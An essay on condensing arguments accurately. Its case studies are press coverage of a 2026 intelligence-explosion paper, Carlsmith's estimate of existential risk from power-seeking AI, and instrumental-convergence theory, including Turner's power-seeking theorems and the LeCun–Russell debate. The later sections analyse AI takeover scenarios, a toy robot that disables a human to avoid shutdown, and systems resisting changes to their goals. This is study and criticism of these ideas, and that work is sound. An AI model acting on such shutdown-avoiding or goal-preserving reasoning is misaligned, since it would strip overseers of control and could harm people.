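The best evidence that something happened is the recollection of one computer scientist, Edward Fredkin, who wrote in an email that the story came from him. He recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim.

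Fredkin's account is the only version that is clearly first-hand. But he was recalling, fifty years later, an objection from the audience, and he did not mention anyone testing it. If his memory is right, somebody trained a network on pictures of tanks and somebody suspected that it had learned to recognize the weather. The entry for whether it actually had should be "no source found".

Debunkings also lose nuance when people summarize them. In a message to the mailing list nettime, Mateos (2017) summarized Branwen as concluding that the event never happened, which drops Branwen's "probably". Mateos also quoted Branwen's advice to stop repeating the story and use real cases of dataset bias, where a system learns from accidents in how people collected the data. A writer can follow that advice and still teach the same lesson, because it doesn't depend on the tank story.

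### The intelligence-explosion paper and its press

The third claim is recent and easy to trace. It comes from a paper about what might happen if AI systems took over AI research, which 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026. The best-known authors are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, not for their employers.

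In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They write that "preliminary evidence suggests" one is possible, and that productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold" for it, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also list forces that could slow it down: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. They think the evidence, though mixed, suggests that these could be overcome.

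On timing, "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest that AI research projects lasting months "will be automated by mid-2028". According to an endnote, the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The 2028 date assumes that the faster rate continues. At the older rate, reaching tasks of the same length would take more than twice as long.

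The paper's most quotable figure is a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes full automation of AI research, which has not happened. It also depends on *r*, the return to research effort. Each advance adds enough research capacity to make the next one come faster if *r* is above 1, but progress fades if it is below 1.

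The paper's calculation uses averages from earlier estimates, which imply an *r* of about 1.4, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks in computing power and data. The earlier estimates cover three subfields of AI, and for two of them the 90% interval for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress would not accelerate.

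A news story has no room for all this, and four reports from the first two days made different choices about what to include: Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), for Axios; Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), for The Next Web; *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), from Brazil's Exame; and 정's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (2026), for the Korean site iNews24.

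| Report | Hedges kept | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Axios (Olson) | An explosion is "far from certain"; most of the obstacles | One sentence has "will" where the authors have "could"; no mid-2028 date |
| The Next Web (Stan) | "Some tentative extrapolations"; extinction only "at the extreme" | Projects "could be" automated by mid-2028, where the authors have "will be" |
| Exame | No explosion yet; obstacles; much uncertainty; the speed-up happens only if nothing holds it back | "Tentative" is gone; the year and a half has no starting point |
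| iNews24 (정) | Automation "could" happen if trends continue; extinction only in the worst case | "Tentative" and the obstacles are gone; the forecast becomes the researchers' own |

Olson's article contains both the strongest overstatement and one of the clearest corrections. Olson writes near the top that AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, but reports further down, under "Reality check", that the authors consider one far from certain. A reader who stops after the first few paragraphs sees only the prediction. The rest of the article covers the obstacles but omits the authors' view that the evidence suggests they could be overcome, so even someone who finishes it may underrate the argument.

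Exame kept the most caveats of the four but still made a mistake that could shift the whole forecast. It reported that progress would be ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing got in the way, but left out the words "after full automation". Without them, a reader in September 2026 will count forward to spring 2028, which is earlier than the date the paper gives for automating months-long projects. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same paper, kept the condition in only a few words.

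According to 정 at iNews24, the researchers judged that most complex projects of several months could be automated within two years. The date is about right, but the paper attributed it to "some tentative extrapolations", which the researchers reported without endorsing. Their own, vaguer conclusion was that there would be much more automation over the next few years and that full automation was a possibility to take seriously.

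Some of the drift came from sources other than journalists. The paper's abstract describes AI as "on track" to take over most of the work of AI research in the next few years, which is firmer than that conclusion, and Exame repeated the abstract's claim accurately. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a short version on the website of the first author's institute, leaves out both the threshold that systems have not yet reached and the paper's remark about "much uncertainty". It mentions two obstacles only to suggest that the feedback loop could overcome them.

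InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, seems to have picked up that omission from GovAI's version, which it follows closely in places. When it discusses what might prevent an intelligence explosion, it cites the authors "according to Axios". The original paper, which sets out all of its obstacles at length, was free to read online.

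Other outlets went further. ABC Color's *22 gurús de la IA piden normas* (2026), from Paraguay, reported that advances which used to take years now take months, presenting the paper's central hypothetical as a current fact. In South Korea, 최's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…"지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망"* (2026) opens with extinction as an extreme case, but its headline includes a quotation that does not appear in the paper, which translates roughly as "an intelligence explosion would mean the end of humanity".

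Quotation marks are even weaker evidence when the quotation has been translated. The paper ends with a warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Guardian, prints this as a direct quotation about an *information* explosion. Anyone who translated it back into English would have a quotation, credited to Hinton and Bengio, about something the paper does not discuss.

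## Condensing an argument step by step

Once a writer has found the right version of a text, it is best to decide on most cuts before drafting, because a missing condition is hard to notice in fluent prose.

1. Number the premises, even if the author didn't.
2. Mark the load-bearing ones, meaning those without which the conclusion no longer follows.
3. Copy every quantifier and condition ("some", "by", "unless") into a list.
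4. Add the author's confidence to the list.
5. Fix the length.
6. Cut examples and history first, then supporting detail, and conditions last.
7. Quote the sentence that carries the most weight, or the part of it that is hardest to paraphrase.
8. Check the draft against the list. For each missing entry, ask whether a reader would now accept or reject a different claim.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a good text to practise on because he numbered his premises and gave each a probability. Many people have also condensed it, so their summaries can be compared. Carlsmith wrote the report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and made it public in April 2021. He described its views as his own and not the organization's in his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, so a summary that says "Open Philanthropy estimates" would misattribute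 them.

### Six premises and their product

The report examines whether AI systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Carlsmith is concerned with APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model reasonably accurately the effects of gaining power.

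| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, assuming the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways when deployed are much harder to develop than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
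| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. The probabilities in the middle column are conditional. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is his probability that AI would disempower humanity if the first four premises were true, including the trillion dollars of damage, not his overall probability of disempowerment. He gives those four premises about a 14% chance of all being true, and 40% of that is 5.4%. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, multiplying them is valid even if the premises depend on one another.

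Carlsmith also states that the figures cover only the period up to 2070 and would be higher for later dates. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, he explained that he used 2070 to remind his audience that they would probably live to see whether the claims were right.

He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. (In comments on the 2021 draft, he gave the bottom of the range as 0.1%.) He would also add a percentage point or two, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident.

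Carlsmith put his overall estimate above 10% in a note from May 2022. He had already given that figure in the March talk, where he said he had become more worried about premises 2 to 5 in particular but hadn't settled on new numbers.

Steps 3 and 4 therefore produce a list like this:

- by 2070
- each probability assumes the earlier premises
- only misaligned power-seeking by AI, not people misusing AI
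- "strong" incentives, "much" harder, "some" systems, "nearly all" of humanity, "permanently"
- rough personal estimates, held lightly, with a little to add for other routes
- about 5% in April 2021, above 10% by May 2022

Step 2 is harder because the broader worry, unlike the calculation, doesn't depend on all six premises. Replying to a comment on the draft, Carlsmith wrote that practically any catastrophe of this kind would involve premises 4 to 6, while premises 2 and 3 could be false. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. So premise 2 is reasonable to cut early. Premise 3 should stay longer, because it explains how dangerous systems might come into use.

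### Quoting, ordering and merging

Premise 3 is also the best one to quote, but it is 45 words long, so any short summary has to paraphrase most of it. *AI Probability Trees*, a forum post that lists the premises with their numbers, shortens it to the claim that aligned systems are much harder to build than "ones that just seem aligned". But a system can be attractive to deploy without seeming aligned. Carlsmith thinks some people might knowingly deploy a risky system because it is useful or because they are competing with others. A reader of the short version might reject the premise because safety tests would expose a system that only seemed aligned, but exposing it would not stop someone who is willing to deploy it anyway.

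The post gives the full wording further down, so a reader who gets that far can correct the mistake. But a summary can avoid it by keeping the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy". In the experiment with medical abstracts, keeping the source's wording also seemed to protect the content in later retellings.

*AI Probability Trees* also drops the word "much" when it describes a world where premise 3 is false. In that description, safe systems are as easy to build as dangerous ones, but the premise is also false if safe systems are only somewhat harder to build.

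When a writer paraphrases, it helps to say so. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has a table that sets its own claims beside Carlsmith's premises, with a note that the two are not identical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the six premises and explains in a footnote that he has added labels and made the conditional premises unconditional, so a reader can easily undo both changes.

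However, Thorstad introduces the premises with "Carlsmith holds that", and his footnote does not mention that Carlsmith only assigned them probabilities. Carlsmith gave premises 3 and 5 40% each, so he thinks each is more likely false than true, even if the earlier premises are true. "Carlsmith assesses the argument that" would have been accurate.

Carlsmith states the premises more briefly in the abstract, where he leaves the trillion-dollar threshold out of premise 4. His probabilities apply to the fuller wording near the end of the report, so a writer who quotes them should take the premises from there.

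Carlsmith's numbered premises have to stay in their original order. Premise 5's 40% assumes a trillion dollars of damage, and a reader who sees that premise first won't know this. An explanation of why an AI system would seek power can go anywhere, and a writer might want to start with it because it is central to the worry. The conclusion can also come first, since it is not one of the steps. It probably should, given how often conclusions disappeared from the chains of medical summaries.

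Reducing the number of premises causes a similar problem. If a writer deletes premise 2, on incentives, and multiplies the other five probabilities, the result is 6.4%, a figure Carlsmith never gave. A summarizer who wants fewer premises can use the three-premise version in his appendix, which also leaves out incentives but lowers the probability of the alignment premise from 40% to 35% to compensate. He reasons that without strong incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. He gives the remaining steps a combined probability of 20%, so the total is still about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%).

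Some critics would prefer fewer premises. The Alignment Newsletter (2021) reports that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares expects splitting the argument into six claims will usually make the final probability too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk but points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. A summarizer who agrees with Soares should still keep Carlsmith's structure.

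### A number the author has changed

*AI Probability Trees* gives Carlsmith's old probabilities and notes that he "no longer fully endorses these", but doesn't say whether he raised or lowered them. *Summary* (rileyharris, 2023) gives only the new total. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, another forum post, gives both totals and mentions that a year passed between them.

A summary that includes the six probabilities should give both totals. The six multiply to 5%, so a reader who sees them with only the later total, "above 10%", will suspect an arithmetic error. The writer can't update the six, because Carlsmith hadn't settled on new values. If there is room for only one total, it should be the later one, with its date, since he had stopped endorsing the earlier one.

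The total can double without a dramatic change to any premise. In an invented example, premises 2 to 5 rise to 95%, 47%, 77% and 47%, the other two stay the same, and the product is 10%. So "he doubled his estimate" is roughly true but may suggest a bigger change of mind than he had about any one premise.

Even the later figure is now more than four years old, so a summary should put it in the past tense. It should do the same with his job at Open Philanthropy, since Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving. If a writer introduces him as an Anthropic employee and then quotes the 2022 estimate, readers may think the estimate reflects what he has seen there.

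### Three summaries

At about 150 words, a summary can keep all six premises:

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. He argued that power helps with many goals, so AI systems with the wrong goals could have reason to seek it. The 5% is the product of the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the earlier ones. First, people can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%). Second, they have strong incentives to build it (80%). Third, systems that in practice won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy" (40%). Fourth, some deployed systems do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power (65%). Fifth, this permanently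 disempowers nearly everyone (40%). Sixth, that disempowerment drastically worsens humanity's prospects (95%). Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact numbers, and he would have raised the total slightly to include catastrophes that skip a step.

This version keeps everything on the list but omits Carlsmith's reasons for each number and the range of 1% to 40%. The omissions don't distort his argument, because "held the numbers lightly" is close to his own wording. Anyone planning to base a decision on the 5% should still see the range.

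The words "in practice" stand for part of Carlsmith's definition, in which a system only has to avoid misaligned power-seeking in the situations it actually encounters. An editor might cut them as padding, and a reader could then think that a safe system must behave well in every possible situation, which is a much stricter requirement.

At about 50 words, the separate probabilities have to go:

> Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that people may deploy powerful AI with the wrong goals because safe AI could be much harder to build. Since power helps with many goals, such AI could seek it and permanently disempower humanity. He put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to above 10% in 2022.

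A reader can still follow the reasoning but can't see which steps Carlsmith doubted most. The summary also omits the incentives, the trillion-dollar threshold and the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Omitting that last premise is fair here, because at 95% it barely changes the overall probability. rileyharris, who asked Carlsmith for feedback, also leaves it out of the concluding list and discusses it in a footnote. A summary for readers who might welcome a future run by AI would have to include it, because that is the premise they would dispute.

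The omission that comes closest to distortion is how tentative Carlsmith was about his numbers. The word "about" and the doubling of his estimate in a year both suggest uncertainty, but a reader could still mistake the numbers for measurements. If the editor allows five more words, they should be "though he held both lightly".

At about 15 words, only the conclusion is left:

> In 2022 Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI above 10% by 2070.

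This version omits the argument, the earlier estimate and every sign of uncertainty except "above". A writer can present what remains as Carlsmith's estimate without distortion, but calling it his argument would be misleading, because a reader might then conclude that he had no reasons, or guess at the wrong ones.

Carlsmith shortened his own work differently. *Shorter version of report on existential risk* introduces a version less than half as long as the original, then offers an "even shorter version", which is a quotation from the conclusion about building something like a second advanced species that people do not yet understand and may not be able to control. The quotation keeps the worry but omits the estimate and the date.

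That fits Carlsmith's remark in the full report that his main point is the "disturbingly substantive risk" that people alive today, or their children, will see humanity lose control, rather than the specific numbers. But readers will disagree about how large a "substantive" risk is, and Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they would communicate his views better than such phrases, so a writer with only 15 words should usually keep the number.

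### Two faulty versions

The first faulty version reports the product as an unconditional forecast:

> Carlsmith forecasts a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

This version wrongly widens the scope of the estimate. The 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, though it doesn't assume that any of them is, because the multiplication already allows for each one to fail. It therefore leaves out, for example, people using AI to do terrible things. A reader who considers misuse the main danger would reject the 5% as too low, although Carlsmith was not estimating that risk. The word "forecasts" is also too strong, since he warned that he hadn't made the premises precise enough for the kind of forecast that prediction markets need. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* makes nearly the same mistake about scope when it gives advanced AI a roughly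 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070.

Leaving out Carlsmith's 5% estimate can be worse. The Alignment Newsletter begins with a "quick version" of the argument, in which people try to prevent the catastrophe but "will probably fail". Quoted alone, that passage would make Carlsmith sound as if he expected disaster. The newsletter corrects this impression further down, where it gives the estimate and explains why he considered it a lower bound.

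The second faulty version drops the date:

> Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI at about 5%, and later above 10%.

Leaving out the 2070 date makes Carlsmith sound less worried than he was, because readers will take the figures to cover all of the future. In the original calculation, he gave a 35% chance that people would not be able to build APS systems by 2070, and those cases add nothing to the 5% total. But people might build the systems later, such as in 2080. If they eventually did so in all of those cases, and the later premises had the same probabilities, the total would be about 8% instead of 5%.

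Omitting the date distorts the estimate more when someone restates it as the probability that no catastrophe will happen. One commenter on Carlsmith's announcement restated his 5% as about 95% confidence that there would be no "such disaster between now and 2070", and objected that this was far too confident. The restatement is fair because it keeps both the date and the kind of disaster. Without the date, Carlsmith would seem to be 95% sure that power-seeking AI will never cause an existential catastrophe, a much stronger claim than he made.

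## Restating instrumental convergence without adding malice or inevitability

Carlsmith's argument relies on the idea that power helps with many goals. Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence. Many different final goals (goals an agent has for their own sake) give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a boat have different final goals, but both have a reason to want money, even if neither cares about money itself.

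Summaries of instrumental convergence often add malice, describing machines that hate people or want to rule them. Others add inevitability, describing machines that turn on people whatever their designers do. The malice comes mostly from critics, but both critics and supporters have added inevitability.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He again explained why in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013): most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better results.

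Omohundro's claim is broad but conditional, and a summary needs to convey both. Omitting "unless explicitly counteracted" turns it into a prediction of behavior that no designer could prevent, while omitting "of any design" makes it sound like a fault that only careless engineers need to worry about. The word "drive" can also mislead because it suggests hunger or lust, and in 2013 Omohundro himself compared AI drives to human and animal ones. He meant only that both are tendencies an agent will act on unless something stops it.

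The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis with more qualifiers. He wrote that reaching certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that a broad spectrum of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these intermediate goals. His version allows for exceptions among goals, situations and agents.

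Bostrom's abstract makes the firmer claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". Anyone who cites only the abstract uses Bostrom's own words but omits both "likely" and the range of situations. A blog post from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, quotes the full wording and draws the modest conclusion that the behaviour of superintelligent AI becomes "slightly more predictable".

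### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the thesis mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

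The following example is much smaller than theirs. An agent starts at a fork and ends up in one of four outcomes, where it stays for good.

```
start --- left ----> A
      --- right ---> junction ---> B, C or D
```

Suppose only the reward at the final outcome counts, and the four outcomes have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. An optimal agent goes left in the six where the 4 falls on A, and right in the other 18, where it falls on B, C or D. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

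The proof takes any reward function that makes left the better choice and swaps the rewards of A and B. The highest reward is now at B, so right is better. Every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so a majority can never favour left. This works because the right branch contains a copy of the left one plus further options. The theorem requires symmetries of this kind, and by "most reward functions" Turner and his co-authors mean a majority of the ways to shuffle rewards among states.

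"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent at A can expect 1/2, while an agent at the junction can pick the best of three rewards and expect 3/4. Going right therefore seeks power by this definition, although nothing in the calculation represents a desire for power.

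Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man to illustrate why most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Death leads to a single game-over state, while survival leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's score.

Summaries can easily omit the limits of this result. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds, and the researchers acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their main conclusions to generalize but had not proved it. The most widely applicable theorem also concerns agents that maximize average reward over the long run, and irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry it needs.

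The word "most" also needs care, because the theorem gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. In the example, a developer who puts the highest reward on A gets an optimal agent that goes left, regardless of the 18 reward functions he didn't choose.

In some environments, seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a world in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to less power is optimal twice as often as the other.

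The theorem also did not cover harm to people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. A summary such as "Mathematicians have proved that AI will take power from humans" presents their conjecture as a theorem and omits its conditions.

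### The thesis misread as malice

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against fears of an AI takeover in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They described this as a fear of "power-hungry robots deciding, of their own volition, to take over the world". They suggested that people assume intelligence and dominance go together because intelligence helped our primate ancestors achieve dominance. They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and that even among animals the desire to dominate seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

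LeCun and Zador's argument that AI would lack a survival instinct is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence produces ambition. But instrumental convergence requires only an agent that pursues a goal competently and can pursue it better if it stays switched on, whether or not it has such an instinct. They came close to this premise themselves when they defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal".

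Steven Pinker shared this reading. His earlier Popular Science article, *We're told to fear robots*, traced fears of a robot uprising partly to "a Nietzschean will to power".

LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on the problem, replied with a toy example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal robot presses the button however small the chance of interference, and does so with "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

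The arithmetic supports him. If the human would stop the robot with probability *p*, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* by leaving the human alone and with certainty by pressing the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot with probability *q*, pressing is better only when *q* is smaller than *p*. LeCun objected that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. If the objective also counts harm to the human as a greater loss than one coffee, the robot never has a reason to press. Russell answered that changing the example does not refute it. That is true, because his claim was only about the example as he defined it, but we can't infer from it what a robot with a different objective would do.

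Russell and LeCun had a real disagreement about how people build AI systems. Russell pointed out that companies already deploy the wrong objectives, such as maximizing clicks on social media. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed course. He argued that people must be able to update objectives because nobody can foresee all their effects. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building very powerful systems with bad objectives that are "(somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental convergence offers one possible explanation of how objectives could become hard to modify. A system has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because afterwards it would no longer pursue the original one.

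Critics of LeCun's article can easily overlook his point that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. He said developers trained a system on an objective in advance, and it then did its task "with no regards to the objective". On that view, the coffee robot is a poor model of a trained system. His claim about autonomy is now outdated, but whether trained systems pursue the objective they were trained on is still a serious question.

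In the thread, LeCun stated the thesis himself, that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead and will therefore come to protect itself, so it would be unfair to report that he never grasped it. He said he understood it but thought it irrelevant to machines that sensible people would build. But he also reintroduced malice by writing of machines "turned evil", and he accused Russell of arguing from "emotions of survival" after Russell had said that the robot had no emotions.

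Yoshua Bengio summarized both sides during the exchange and concluded that the disagreement came down to whether people can handle "the value misalignment problem". Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun corrected one detail, saying that the defensive AI systems he had in mind would resemble police, not soldiers. Press coverage gave readers less detail. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) introduced the debate as being about whether AI will "rise up and murder us all".

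In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, warned that the debate might disorient newcomers because nobody realized that they should have been debating a probability. He thought the question was how likely it is, given a particular environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective, that seeking power is optimal or that the agent learns to do it.

### The thesis misread as inevitability

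In a magazine interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell left out the conditions of his own toy example. He said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that if someone threatens it on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you". The robot in the toy example had only one source of reward and a button that carried no risk, but a reader of the interview would think that he was describing robots in general.

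Reference pages by people sympathetic to the thesis make the same change in fewer words. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* begins with goals that "most intelligences" will have, then concludes that because a few goals help with almost all final goals, "all advanced AIs will pursue these instrumental goals". This changes "almost all" to "all" and treats a reason to do something as a certainty of doing it. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* starts with a careful definition, qualified by words such as "hypothesised" and "possible", but its next sentence lists goals towards which "all intelligent agents would converge".

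By contrast, EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* says that virtually any AI system should have such a tendency by default "unless explicitly counteracted by human designers". This keeps the most important condition but omits Omohundro's restriction to sufficiently advanced systems.

Critics also overstate the thesis. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) reports Omohundro as warning that, for AI systems "of the kind we already have", goals will "always justify the means". A harmless chess program is a counterexample to that version, but not to the claim in Omohundro's abstract, which is about sufficiently advanced systems.

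Getting from "power is useful for many goals" to "AI will disempower humanity" takes several further premises:

1. Developers build systems that plan and act towards goals in the world, over long periods.
2. Power serves the goals those systems end up with, and nothing else in their goals outweighs it, such as a commitment to accept correction.
3. The systems recognize that power would help and act accordingly. Having an incentive is not the same as following it.
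4. Seeking power is their best option after allowing for the risk of failure and for cheaper ways to reach the goal.
5. They gain power at people's expense. An agent that merely keeps its options open need not harm anyone.
6. People and other AI systems fail to stop them.
7. The result is a permanent loss of control for humanity as a whole, and not a serious but limited accident.

LeCun mostly doubted that designers would omit safeguards or be unable to correct a mistake. Zador doubted that attacking people would be a robot's best option. Neither objection applies to the claim that power is useful for many goals, so it is equally wrong to write that they refuted instrumental convergence or that they ignored it. Carlsmith attached probabilities to a similar chain of steps, whereas a writer who says "will" treats every step as nearly certain.

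### What Turner and the philosophers have added

On his website, Turner has since warned readers about his own work, calling its focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He says that the 2019 paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as "the optimization target", that is, of assuming that a trained system will try to get reward. Training with rewards strengthens the behaviour that led to them, and the resulting system may pursue something else or nothing in particular. This is close to LeCun's point about systems that run without regard to their objective.

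Turner has added disclaimers to the paper, which a writer relying on an old copy will miss. But he has not withdrawn the theorems, and saying that he has disowned them would be another distortion. He is still proud of the paper and considers it well written within its scope. He also thinks the later results are informative about systems that care about things in the world, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

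In a 2022 sequel, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They argued that the key property of a decision procedure is retargetability, which roughly means that changing something like its reward function redirects it to different outcomes. In the example with four outcomes, an agent could often make mistakes and still go right under most reward functions, if it tends to end up where the reward is higher. Turner thinks this version, unlike the first, has a chance of applying to realistic systems. He was still reluctant to publicize it because he considers common worries about "utility maximization" subtly misguided and feared he would make them worse.

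Turner has also oversimplified his own earlier result. According to the sequel's abstract, most reward functions in fully observable environments have an optimal policy that seeks power. In the original abstract, he limited the claim to environments with certain symmetries.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. He observes that Bostrom recommends humility about such an agent's ends but not about the means it would choose. Anyone who predicts behaviour from instrumental convergence alone is reasoning as if they knew nothing about the agent's goals, an assumption that Gallow's set-up makes explicit and summaries tend to hide. Developers know something about an AI's goals, since they chose its training, but people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about how much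 developers know.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Even if a theorem fails to show that AI systems will seek power, the systems may still do so for reasons the theorem doesn't capture, so a summary should not report that Thorstad has shown AI to be safe.

### Amodei's account of the pessimists

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, restates the argument in order to reject part of it. The essay dates from 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). According to Amodei, pessimists believe that training powerful AI will "inevitably" lead it to seek power or deceive people. In their view, a model trained on many tasks learns that gaining power helps with all of them, then applies this in the real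 world.

Amodei objects that this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He says it assumes AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models are psychologically complex, with humanlike motivations picked up from their training text.

Amodei's restatement adds a mechanism, in which a model learns a habit in training and then generalizes it. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are about what would be useful to an agent with a given goal. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might never learn such a habit but still work out that more resources would help with a particular task.

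The people Amodei seemed to be describing objected strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the "monomaniacally focused" passage a clear strawman and quoted a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, said that the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, has one goal because that makes the mechanics easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would produce the same results. One segment of Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a recorded conversation with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, is titled "The 'Inevitability' Strawman". Stewart had also complained that Amodei did not name the critics he was answering.

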